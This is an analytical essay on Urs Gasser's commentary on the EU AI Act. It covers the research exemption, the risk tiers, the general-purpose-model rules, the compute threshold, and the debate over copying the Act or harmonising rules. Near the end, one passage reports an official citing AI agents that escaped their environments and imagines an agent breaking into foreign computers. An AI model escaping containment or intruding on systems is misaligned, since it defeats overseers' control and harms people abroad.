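# Urs Gasser on the EU AI Act

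## The 2023 editorial and the law it described

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. It takes a risk-based approach, sorting uses of AI by the harm they could do and attaching stricter duties to the more dangerous ones. Urs Gasser, a scholar who has followed the Act since before it became law, called it a landmark in a one-page *Science* editorial in June 2023.

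Gasser, a Swiss legal scholar, holds a chair in public policy and the governance of new technology at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). From 2009 to 2021 he ran Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, as its executive director (TUM, *Prof. Dr. Urs Gasser*). While there, he wrote *A Layered Model for AI Governance* with the computer scientist Virgilio Almeida (Gasser and Almeida, 2017). The paper proposed three layers of rules (technical, ethical, and social and legal) and suggested that standards for algorithms could come first and national legislation later, once applications had matured.

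### What the Act regulates

The Act defines the "AI systems" it covers broadly, as machine-based systems that work with some autonomy and infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This definition would be unworkable if the same duties applied to every system. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, therefore built its proposal around the use of AI rather than the technology itself. For example, software that classifies text can screen job applicants or catch spam, but only screening applicants brings heavy obligations.

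The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans these practices. One is social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits.
- High risk. These uses are legal on conditions. A company that sells CV-sorting software to recruiters must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible.
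- Limited risk. The duty here is openness. People who talk to a chatbot should know that it is a chatbot.
- Minimal risk. Spam filters belong here, and Eurac Research's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* expects most AI systems to join them, with next to no obligations.

Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks, have a separate set of rules alongside these levels.

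Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops a system and supplies it in the EU under its own name. "Deployers", who use a system professionally, also have duties, as do importers, distributors and manufacturers who build AI into their products. According to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's opening articles, the law covers providers anywhere who sell into the EU, and foreign companies that run a system abroad if someone uses its output inside the EU. For example, a Texan firm that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon has to comply. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and people who use AI in their private lives have no duties as deployers.

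The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament agreed its own version in June 2023, and negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, gave final approval on 21 May 2024, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules apply in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply in August 2026, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

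### What Gasser wrote

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. This text was Parliament's position for three-way talks with the Council and the Commission, not the final law. IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward* reported that the talks began that same evening.

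Gasser's editorial, *An EU landmark for AI governance* (Gasser, 2023), appeared online the next day and in print in the 23 June issue of *Science*. According to TUM, the journal had invited "initial thoughts" on what the draft might mean for researchers if it became law, and the editorial is best read as quick thoughts on a draft. The four claims discussed below all come from its opening passage, which TUM reproduces.

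Gasser's main claim is that the draft was "the most ambitious framework to date" for steering how people develop and use AI. He also writes that Parliament's vote "echoes" calls for guardrails from researchers in several disciplines. The word is well chosen because it doesn't imply that the researchers caused anything. The Commission had proposed the Act more than two years earlier, before ChatGPT existed, so calls from scientists in 2023 may have added to the pressure on Parliament but cannot have been the origin of the law.

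Gasser then predicts effects beyond Europe's borders. Some of these don't depend on other governments copying the Act, because it binds foreign companies directly. Finally, he advises AI researchers to use the time before the text is final to "brace for impact".

Gasser has since written about the Act at greater length. He discussed it as one regime among many in a 2024 book chapter, *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field*, which he wrote while the Act was still a draft. His essay *Governing AI With Intelligence* followed in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in summer 2024. In February 2026, he and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, professor of internet governance at Oxford, discussed the Act's revision in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. The article draws on their book *Guardrails*, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Urs Gasser* page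 dates to March 2024.

### A landmark in what sense?

People call a law a landmark when it is the first of its kind, the broadest, or the most effective. A law can be one of these without being the others, and Gasser's passage supports some of these descriptions better than others.

He calls the draft "groundbreaking", which comes close to claiming that the EU was first but does not say so. The European Parliament did make that claim in *AI Act*, a press release from May 2023 that promised "the world's first rules on Artificial Intelligence". The claim was too strong, because China had already adopted interim measures on generative AI by the time the EU's negotiators reached their deal, as Eurac Research points out. The European Commission now uses the phrase "first-ever comprehensive legal framework", which is much easier to defend because the word "comprehensive" narrows the claim.

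Gasser had good grounds for calling the Act "ambitious", since its aims and breadth could be judged from a draft. The other national efforts he picks out in his 2024 chapter are narrower or were less far along. China's measures deal with generative AI offered to the public, the US executive order sets standards for government agencies, and the Canadian and Brazilian bills were also drafts. In *Issues in Science and Technology*, he called the approved Act the most comprehensive of the hundreds of bills introduced in Europe and the United States. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, like Gasser, uses the word "landmark". In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, she contrasts the EU's choice of binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that most regulators had settled for. This is a somewhat different point from breadth, and arguably a better reason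 to call the Act a landmark, since many ethics guidelines cover all of AI but are not binding.

Gasser does not say in the passage whether the Act works, so citing the editorial as his verdict that it does would misrepresent him. He writes that the Act "aims to" safeguard fundamental rights, and nobody could have said more in June 2023, because no authority had yet applied the text. More than three years later, the question is still open. EU officials insist that the law is strong enough because companies that fail to assess and reduce risks face very large fines or even bans, but AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) still treated the matter as a question in October 2026. Gasser seems to have had this gap between aims and effects in mind by 2024, when he asked for "governance in action, not only on the books".

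### Did researchers need to brace?

The advice to researchers is the most concrete part of the passage, and readers can check it against the Act's final text. On a first reading, the advice seems unnecessary because the Act has a research exemption.

The exemption has two main parts. Article 2(6) exempts any AI system or model developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI, including commercial products, until the system or model goes on the market or into service. The law still covers tests in real-world conditions. Lawmakers justified the exemption by the freedom of science in *Recital 25*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Gasser had already come across the idea by 2017, when he and Almeida cited Matthew Scherer's proposal for a public body that could let researchers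 work in certain settings without strict liability.

In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025), two researchers at the University of Tübingen, argue that the research exemption protects far fewer people than it seems to. When machine-learning researchers publish a paper, they usually upload the code and the trained model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, and the big conferences encourage them to do it. The argument depends on whether that upload still counts as research.

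They argue that Article 2(6) mentions only systems "put into service", which means supplied directly to a user for first use or used in-house. Uploading a model for anyone to download looks more like placing it on the market, which is a different legal act. Article 2(8) doesn't help, in their view, because its protection ends when a model is placed on the market. The Act counts free supply as well, so it doesn't matter that the download costs nothing. If whoever uploads the model also puts a small demo on a website, the model and its interface together make up an AI system, and the high-risk duties apply to systems.

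If a doctoral student trains a model to rank job applicants and posts a demo with the paper, the student or the university may, on this reading, have become the provider of a high-risk system. A provider has to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, document the design and the data, and plan for failures. Fines for breaches go up to 15 million euros, and although lawmakers mainly had companies in mind, universities can be fined too. An open-source licence would not exempt the student, because the Act's exception for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems.

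The argument is weakest on the phrase "commercial activity". Supply counts as making available on the market only if it happens in the course of a commercial activity, and a student's upload does not sound commercial. Wernick and Meding reply with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, under which the answer depends on how regular the supply is, what kind of body the supplier is and what it intends. Non-profit bodies can qualify. Wernick and Meding conclude that professional activity in general is enough. That may be right, but the same handbook excludes occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists, and a single upload by a university lab seems closer to those than to a business. They also fairly quote people who disagree with them, including the Commission, which says that the Act does not apply to research before anyone markets the result or puts it into operation,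 and the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, who finds the Act "largely not applicable to research activities".

They overstate the reach of the bans in Article 5. In their view, even in-house research on a prohibited practice could create liability, because the research exemption does not cover that article. But Article 2(6) exempts pure research from the whole Regulation and makes no exception for Article 5. The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) explicitly makes that exception, so its omission from Article 2(6) appears deliberate.

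The exposure is also narrower than the title of Wernick and Meding's paper suggests. They accept that somebody who publishes a faster training algorithm has nothing to comply with, because the work falls into no regulated category. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider states. They therefore advise academics to publish the model without an interface, and to say that it is for scientific research only and not for any high-risk use. They admit that this works poorly for general-purpose models, and not at all where the dangers are obvious.

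Corporate labs publish papers and models much as universities do, but they are in a harder position. They can't easily claim "sole purpose" when the work may end up in a product, and their uploads look more commercial than a student's. If anyone in the research community had reason to worry about the Act, corporate labs did, including those outside Europe, because the Act can apply to them too.

So the advice was reasonable in June 2023, especially since critics had faulted early drafts of the Act for having no research exemption. Since then, the Act's main effect on academic researchers has been uncertainty about what they may upload. The high-risk duties that would burden the student with the hiring demo do not apply before December 2027. Wernick and Meding asked the EU either to amend the Act or to issue an authoritative interpretation confirming the freedom to publish. In July 2026, lawmakers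 rewrote other parts of Article 2 in the EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, but they left both research paragraphs unchanged.

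## Risk levels and the problem of foundation models

In his 2024 chapter, Gasser compares AI laws on several scales with opposite approaches at either end, and warns that most countries' rules are a mixture. Three of these scales matter most for the Act.

A government can regulate AI through separate rules for sectors such as health and transport, or through horizontal rules that cover all its uses. Gasser classes the Act as clearly horizontal and gives the UK, Japan and Switzerland as examples of the sectoral approach. The Act does not replace the EU's existing sectoral laws, however, so a company that makes AI-based medical devices may have to comply with both.

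A government also has to choose between hard law, which is binding, and soft law, such as guidelines and technical standards. The Act is hard law, but it relies on soft law for much of the detail. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from high-risk systems, and European standards bodies are supposed to work out what that means in practice. Companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, calls this design a "legal exoskeleton", with binding law on the outside and technical standards within.

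Gasser also distinguishes outcome-based laws from procedural ones. An outcome-based law specifies a result, such as safety, and lets companies decide how to achieve it. A procedural law prescribes steps, on the assumption that they will lead to a good result. Gasser counts the Act as procedural because it requires steps such as risk assessment. A company that sells CV-sorting software has to manage risks and keep records, but the Act sets no maximum rate of unfair rejections. In principle, the company could complete every step and still sell software that treats some applicants unfairly. The label fits the high-risk rules better than the bans, since a ban on social scoring prescribes no steps.

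### What the rules do and what they protect

Gasser sorts individual rules by their function, and the Act has rules of all three kinds:

- Constraining rules limit what people may build or use. The bans belong here, and so does the duty to assess a high-risk system before selling it.
- Enabling rules permit or promote AI. The Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision.
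- Levelling rules reduce imbalances, especially of information. Providers of high-risk systems have to explain clearly what their systems can and cannot do.

In his chapter's summary table, Gasser cites the Act only as an example of constraining rules and penalties. He takes his examples of enabling and levelling rules from the United States, Brazil and Canada. This fairly reflects the Act, which focuses mainly on constraints and penalties.

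To describe what rules are for, Gasser adapts the work of Anna Christensen, a Swedish legal theorist who looked for patterns that recur across many laws instead of comparing provisions one by one. He finds four patterns in the Act. The Act protects established rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. It protects established positions, meaning interests that people or industries already have, for example by leaving existing consumer law in place. It helps the market function, because a system that meets the common rules can generally be sold across the EU. Finally, it fosters innovation, a pattern Gasser added to Christensen's scheme. He notes that the Act's provisions mention innovation nearly thirty times.

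One rule can fit several patterns. When a company assesses its hiring software before sale, for example, the assessment protects applicants and opens the whole EU market to the company. The patterns help show that the Act has several purposes, but they are less useful for distinguishing one country's approach from another's, because Gasser also finds all four in the US executive order on AI.

### Counting the bills

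A study that Gasser wrote with Kerstin Vokinger and David Schneider offers a more direct comparison. They collected AI bills from the United States and Europe over seven years, including bills that failed, and sorted them by function. Gasser's essay in Issues in Science and Technology gives the totals:

| Jurisdiction | Listings |
|---|---|
| United States | 285 |
| France | 47 |
| Germany | 42 |
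| European Union | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 22 |
| Switzerland | 6 |

By function, there are 242 listings for regulation (constraining), 102 for knowledge generation (levelling) and 93 for support (enabling).

The function figures count some bills more than once, because a bill with elements of more than one function appears separately under each, according to a note to the chart. The jurisdiction figures seem to include the same double counting, since both sets add up to 437. The number of separate bills must be smaller, but the totals do not show by how much.

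According to Gasser's chapter, the study's main finding is that US proposals lean more towards enabling AI than European ones do. The totals are not enough to confirm this because they do not split the functions by country. But even if all 93 supportive listings were American, they would make up only a third of the American total, so the finding does not mean that most American bills promoted AI.

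Counting bills also gives them all roughly equal weight. The AI Act can account for at most three of the EU's 35 listings, although it probably matters more than all the others combined. Many of the bills never became law. The study was still under review when Gasser cited it in 2024, and it seems not to have been published since. Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025) address some of the same topics in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, which covers 129 regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada.

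The American figures are now badly out of date. State legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. AI bills often borrow language from one another, according to an analysis of 1,804 state and federal bills by the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). A high count may therefore partly reflect many copies of the same idea.

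### Is the Act really risk-based?

Gasser describes the Act as risk-based, as its drafters do. The legal scholar Martin Ebers disputes this. He thinks risk-based regulation is the right approach to AI, but that important parts of the Act do not follow it.

His argument starts from a standard. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Ebers holds that a law built on this idea should weigh risks against benefits, use evidence to decide what is dangerous, and make burdens proportionate to the danger. It should also regulate what a technology is used for rather than the technology itself, and allow for correction when lawmakers get a risk wrong. He then argues that the Act falls short in several ways:

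- It largely leaves out benefits. Suppose that an opaque neural network finds tumours more accurately than a model whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets the manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does.
- It rests on little evidence. The Commission admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on public consultations. Parliament and the Council later added uses to the lists with little or no explanation.
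- It works from a fixed list of sensitive uses instead of judging each case. Software that merely removes duplicate applications from a recruiter's files can fall on the high-risk list, and the provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption. Self-driving cars are largely outside the Act.
- It defines AI so broadly that predictable, rule-following software can carry the same duties as machine learning.
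- It overlaps with other EU laws and regulators, so companies may have to do similar work twice without making anyone safer.
- It treats violations of fundamental rights as matters of degree. Ebers thinks that an act either violates a right or does not, and that averaging harm over a whole society can hide a severe harm to one person.

The point about rights does not fit well with the others, because if rights cannot be measured by degrees of risk, the fault lies in risk-based regulation itself. An Act that followed the approach more faithfully would have the same fault. The point about overlapping laws is mostly a complaint about cost.

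The objections about evidence and the fixed list are stronger, because they concern whether the risk levels match real dangers. Still, lawmakers had a reason to prefer a list. A company can look up whether its product is on it, whereas a case-by-case test would leave many companies guessing or judging their own products. The Act also requires the Commission to consider benefits before it adds a use to the list. Ebers himself thinks the Commission could repair much of the damage by issuing guidelines and changing the list.

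None of this contradicts Gasser's description of the Act as sorting uses by risk and attaching duties to each level, which is true even if lawmakers sorted some uses badly. Gasser deliberately avoids judging individual laws in his chapter, so he doesn't address Ebers's question of whether the Act does this well. Ebers's further objection, about foundation models, is harder to reconcile with Gasser's description.

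### A model with no fixed use

Suppose a company trains a general chatbot model and sells access to it. One customer uses the model to rank job applicants, and another uses it to suggest recipes. The Commission's 2021 proposal could classify the first product as high-risk and the second as minimal or limited risk, but it had no category for the model itself, which has no fixed use.

The customer that ranks applicants would have to answer for the quality of the data behind its product, even though it did not choose the model's training data and may know very little about it. The company that does know about the data would have had no duties of its own.

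The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and others raised the problem in a public consultation in August 2021, according to Uuk, who works for the institute. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France took over the chair in 2022 and pursued the idea. By the end of that year, the member states had agreed on a Council text that gave providers of general-purpose systems some duties.

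OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament responded in June 2023 with much more detailed duties.

The legal scholar Samson Esayas describes the European Parliament's proposed rules for foundation models in the Berkman Klein Center's November 2023 essay *The EU AI Act*. Gasser took part in the conference that led to the essay, but BI Norwegian Business School's *Employee Profile* lists it among Esayas's publications. Under Parliament's text, every provider of a foundation model would have had to identify and reduce risks before putting the model on the market. Providers would also have had to limit energy use and register the model in an EU database, along with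 any risks they had not dealt with. If the model generated content, they would have had to tell users that a machine had made it, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted works used in training. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned in an open letter that such rules could drive innovative companies out of Europe.

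Esayas thinks the EU was lucky that ChatGPT appeared while Parliament could still change the text. Uuk disagrees that it caught lawmakers unprepared. The Slovenian and French proposals came before ChatGPT, which supports Uuk's view that lawmakers knew about the gap. But Esayas has a point about timing, because Parliament wrote its detailed rules only after ChatGPT had made the problem urgent, and changing the Act would have been much harder if it had already been law.

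Negotiators settled on two tiers in December 2023. As Uuk explains, providers of what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the material they used for training. Providers of open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their model poses "systemic risk". Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. Their providers, including open-source ones, must also test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

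Parliament had wanted every provider of a foundation model to look for risks and reduce them, but the final Act requires this only of the upper tier. The Act does address the hiring company's problem, because the company that trained the model now has to share what its customers need to know.

The chatbot model and the products built on it now fall under different parts of the Act. The hiring tool is high-risk because of its use, whatever model it contains. The model's provider has separate duties that don't depend on what customers do with the model. Kaminski notes that the rules for general-purpose AI came late in the drafting and depart from the rest of the Act's framework. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI laws, classes the EU's approach as a hybrid that covers both applications and technology. Gasser's scales don't capture the distinction between models and their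 applications, although it is one of the most important in the final Act.

### Where systemic risk begins

The Act describes systemic risk only in broad terms, as large-scale harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It assigns models to the upper tier based on the amount of computation used to train them. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk.

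A common rule of thumb estimates this amount as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is there because, for each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to adjust the parameters.

Suppose the chatbot model has 70 billion parameters and the company trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. This is about two-thirds of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Training the same model on 25 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^25 operations and pass the threshold, even if customers still used it only to suggest recipes.

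Ebers objects that computation is a poor measure of risk. A model's risk also depends on its design, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it, and some smaller models outperform larger ones. He also argues that the threshold was political, because France and Germany successfully lobbied for one that would spare their own start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

He is right that computation measures risk only indirectly. In the example, the longer training run might make the model slightly better, but its dangers don't change suddenly at 10^25. The threshold is still practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test and no customer has found a use for it. It makes sense as a rough first filter, which is how the Act treats it. The Commission can place a model in the upper tier on other grounds, and it can change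 the threshold as technology improves. If lobbying did influence the number, that is a reason to revise it, but not necessarily to stop measuring computation.

Gasser does not discuss the two tiers or the computation threshold in his chapter, and he says little about foundation models. He cites the disputes over how the Act should define "foundation models" and related terms as an example of how unsettled the language of AI regulation still was. He also writes that providers must register foundation models in an EU database. Parliament's 2023 text included this requirement, but the final Act does not impose it on model providers.

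Gasser presents the summary of training material as a rule that protects an established position, the economic interests of copyright holders. This was a reasonable reading in 2023, when authors and other rights holders were complaining that AI companies used their work without permission or payment, as Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* describes. But Gasser was writing about Parliament's version, which required a summary of copyrighted material. The final Act requires a summary of the training content in general, which is also useful to people with no copyright to protect, such as researchers who want to know what kinds of text a model was trained on.

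## Whether other countries should follow the EU

In 2023 Gasser expected the Act to have effects well beyond Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this kind of influence the Brussels effect, in which the EU shapes rules abroad through the pull of its market, without coercion or treaties.

The Brussels effect has two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere, although no law there requires it. In the *de jure* form, other governments write similar rules into their own law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, produced both. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok (2025) notes that many multinationals extended their European compliance to other regions, and many governments modeled their privacy laws on the EU's.

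A foreign company that complies with the AI Act only for its European business is not an example of the Brussels effect. For a Texan firm that ranks applicants for a job in Lyon, the effect begins only if the firm treats applicants in Dallas the same way.

Bradford sets five conditions for the *de facto* form:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
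- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them can usually sell anywhere.
- The rules attach to something that cannot move away. A company can move its headquarters, but not its European customers.
- One product for the whole world is cheaper or easier to make than a separate version for the EU.

Drawing on other scholars, Crum (2025) writes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* that the EU's influence also depends on how many international institutions already work on the subject.

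For AI, a lot depends on the last condition. Suppose a separate EU version of a hiring tool would cost 3 million euros a year to maintain, and using the EU version everywhere would cost 2 million in extra work and lost sales. The company saves a million by selling one version, and applicants in Dallas get European protections. If a separate version costs only 1 million, the company saves money by selling two, and applicants in Dallas don't get those protections. The answer probably differs from duty to duty. Few companies would train a worse model for the rest of the world once they had paid for better data, but they could easily provide a human reviewer for applicants in Lyon and not for those in Dallas.

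Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written before ChatGPT appeared. They tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would spread in both ways, and thought the *de facto* form especially likely among large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

### Why Gasser advises against copying

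By 2024 Gasser was more cautious. In Issues in Science and Technology he wrote that the Act "cannot be transplanted wholesale" into the laws of all countries, because AI rules build on a country's existing economic, social and regulatory policies and reflect its cultural values. This does not contradict his 2023 view, since a law can have great influence abroad and still be a poor model for other countries to copy.

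In his chapter, Gasser presents the GDPR as a "cautionary tale" about borrowing law without regard to local conditions, and he is especially worried about countries outside the rich world. He doesn't say what went wrong when other countries imitated the GDPR, so the example is thin. The research he cites elsewhere in the chapter supports his warning better, because it concerns professional culture and willingness to enforce, which a government doesn't get by copying a statute. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied corporate privacy in the United States and Europe and found that support from company leaders and the culture of the privacy profession were critical to results, whichever legal approach lawmakers had chosen. Angela Zhang found that China has strict rules on generative AI but limited willingness to enforce them.

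The Act is also hard to adopt elsewhere because a country that copied its requirement of "appropriate" accuracy would have to write its own technical standards or accept European ones that it had no part in drafting. Kaminski, whose guide to the Act is for American readers, also considers it badly designed for other countries to copy. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), think the Act may well spread, but that its product-safety approach is poorly suited to the EU's wider aims, such as protecting fundamental rights. A country could then adopt the Act's paperwork without the charter of rights and the courts that support it in Europe.

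Gasser's alternative is legal interoperability, in which countries keep different regimes but make parts of them work together. The idea comes from computing, where two different programs can exchange data, and Gasser and John Palfrey extended it to law in their 2012 book *Interop*. The tools include common standards, cooperation between regulators, and mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's approvals. They also include harmonisation, so Gasser does not oppose identical rules as such, only making whole regimes identical.

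Risk assessments are his main example. Suppose the EU forbids the sale of hiring software without an assessment, and another country merely recommends one. If both accept the same document, with the same tests for unfair rejections, the company prepares it once and each country still decides what legal effect it has. The EU and the United States began this work under President Biden, when they agreed to develop common terminology and ways of measuring AI risks. The Council of Europe's AI convention is similarly flexible, because governments may apply its provisions to private companies directly or choose other measures that respect human rights.

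Interoperability has limits, however. Two countries can agree on how to measure unfair rejections and still disagree about how many are tolerable. A shared form makes that disagreement easier to see, but companies still have to satisfy both governments.

### The argument against early harmonisation

Gasser also makes a more general argument, with Mayer-Schönberger, that would apply even to a country very much like the EU. *On the Shoulders of Others* argues that when regulators don't know what they want to achieve or how to achieve it, uniform rules may produce a "suboptimal regulatory lock-in", in which everyone is stuck with rules that pursue the wrong goal, or the right goal by poor means. The two accept that international harmonisation is right when regulators know both, and that uniform rules then save money, much as mass production does. GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*,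 a comment from a Geneva foundation that studies future science, lists the article in the Virginia Journal of Law & Technology for 2025, with "Giants" in place of "Others" in the title.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger draw on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who held that a company can succeed by making a known product more cheaply or by inventing a new one. Nobody can plan invention, so the best way to encourage it is to let many people try different things. The two scholars think AI regulation is still at the invention stage.

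Gasser's argument rests on the claim that regulators do not yet know what they want to achieve or how to achieve it. In a co-written piece in The Regulatory Review, he compares AI with early steam trains, when the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. He also asks what AI should be compared with, since human doctors and lawyers are also biased and make mistakes.

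*A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation*, a version of the argument published in *Foreign Policy* in September 2024, concedes that diverse rules raise transaction costs. But it calls warnings about those costs on behalf of the world's consumers "a bit self-serving" and "analytically flawed". According to the magazine's year-end summary, reposted as *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, the two professors regard worldwide fragmentation as useful while goals remain unsettled. They add that the world has few institutions to support such experiments, and that the financial bodies founded at Bretton Woods in 1944 are a poor model.

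Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* takes a similar view. It calls efforts to consolidate international AI governance "premature" and favours today's decentralised efforts over a central body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea Sam Altman and others have proposed.

The claim about ends is too sweeping, because the case for diversity is much weaker for ends than for means. Countries don't need to experiment to learn that hiring software should not reject people for their race. But regulators don't know whether assessing the software before sale prevents this better than, say, later audits or lawsuits by rejected applicants.

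The comparison with Schumpeter's companies is also incomplete, because bad laws don't disappear as reliably as companies that make bad products. Customers can abandon a product and put its maker out of business, but people have to live with the consequences of a bad law while it remains in force. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger themselves point out that governments tend to keep rules even when evidence suggests changing them. A country can therefore fail to replace a bad law even without an international agreement, although such an agreement makes the problem worse because more governments have to consent to a revision.

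Regulators also can't learn from diversity unless somebody compares the results. If one country requires assessments and another relies on lawsuits, a third can learn from them only when both count unfair rejections the same way. Even then, it has to separate the effects of the laws from the other differences between the two countries. According to Gasser's chapter, lawmakers "often fly in the dark" about what a particular instrument achieves. Lawmakers do exchange some ideas, and members of the US Congress have talked to one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, but conversations about drafting provide little evidence about results. The argument that diversity helps regulators learn therefore depends on interoperability, at least in the form of common measurements.

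Crum reads the Act as experimentalist. Political scientists use this word for systems that set broad goals, let local bodies try different ways of reaching them, compare the outcomes and revise the goals or methods. The Act has some of these features, including the sandboxes that member states have to set up or join. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, likewise describe the Act as adaptive, with provisions for regulatory learning. On this reading, other countries could treat the EU as a partner in an experiment instead of choosing between copying it and ignoring it. Gasser wants something close to this, and it makes the Act look less like a threat to diversity than his warnings about transplants suggest. However, all 27 member states are under the same bans and high-risk duties, which limits how much they can experiment.

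### What diversity costs

In another 2024 *Foreign Policy* essay, Bhaskar Chakravorti argued that small companies have the most to lose from a patchwork of laws because they can't afford to comply with many at once. ProMarket warns that some firms may withdraw from whole markets. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) proposes harmonised rules and safe harbours, which would shield companies from liability under set conditions.

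Joseph Kalmenovitz, Michelle Lowry and Ekaterina Volkova have measured a related problem inside the United States. They used the full text of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, to identify issues that several federal agencies regulate. According to the abstract reproduced in *Rethinking regulatory fragmentation* (2025), this overlap raises companies' costs, lowers their productivity and growth, discourages new entrants and makes small firms more likely to leave an industry. Inconsistency between agencies causes more of this harm than duplication does.

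The comparison with national AI laws is imperfect, because an American firm can't escape its own federal agencies but a small AI company can decide not to sell in Brazil. Still, the finding about inconsistency favours Gasser's remedy, interoperability. Suppose complying with one country's law costs 200,000 euros. A company selling in five countries with unrelated laws would pay 1 million, which is trivial for Google but may be fatal for a start-up with revenue of 2 million. If 120,000 of the cost in each country is for a risk assessment, and all five accept the same one, the total falls to 520,000. Identical laws would reduce it to 200,000. Interoperability therefore achieves more than half of the possible saving while still letting countries learn from five different laws.

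If every country copied the Act, small companies that sell only at home would have to meet its requirements without gaining any European customers.

A second danger is that governments will compete to offer the laxest rules. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between governments, argues that they have to weigh the risks of fragmentation against those of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between regimes. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger assume that countries differ because they are testing ideas. But if a government relaxes its rules to attract data centres, its own people are the most exposed to the risks, and its neighbours learn little about safety. The EU has some protection because its duties apply to companies that sell there, wherever they are based, although political pressure can still weaken those duties.

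Many governments are in no position to experiment with AI regulation. Mathias Risse of Harvard University says countries outside the United States, the EU and China have to position themselves among three existing regimes. Rumman Chowdhury, a US science envoy for AI, returned from Fiji in 2024 concerned that Pacific islanders were getting reliable internet access and generative AI at the same time, with few safeguards. A small island state could benefit from other countries' lessons, but it would need money and staff to apply them.

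Harms that cross borders are the hardest case for Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger. A biased hiring tool mostly hurts applicants in the country that allowed it, and that country can learn from the mistake. But if one country's failed experiment lets an AI agent break into foreign computers, it hurts people whose own governments may have regulated such agents strictly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, pointed to agents that had escaped their environments that summer and promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. Finland and Norway have led a call, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

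Waiting for the results of national experiments seems reckless for dangers of this kind, but the remedy need not be the AI Act. If countries agreed on a short list of minimum duties for developers of the most capable models, they would deal with much of the problem and remain free to differ on matters such as hiring software.

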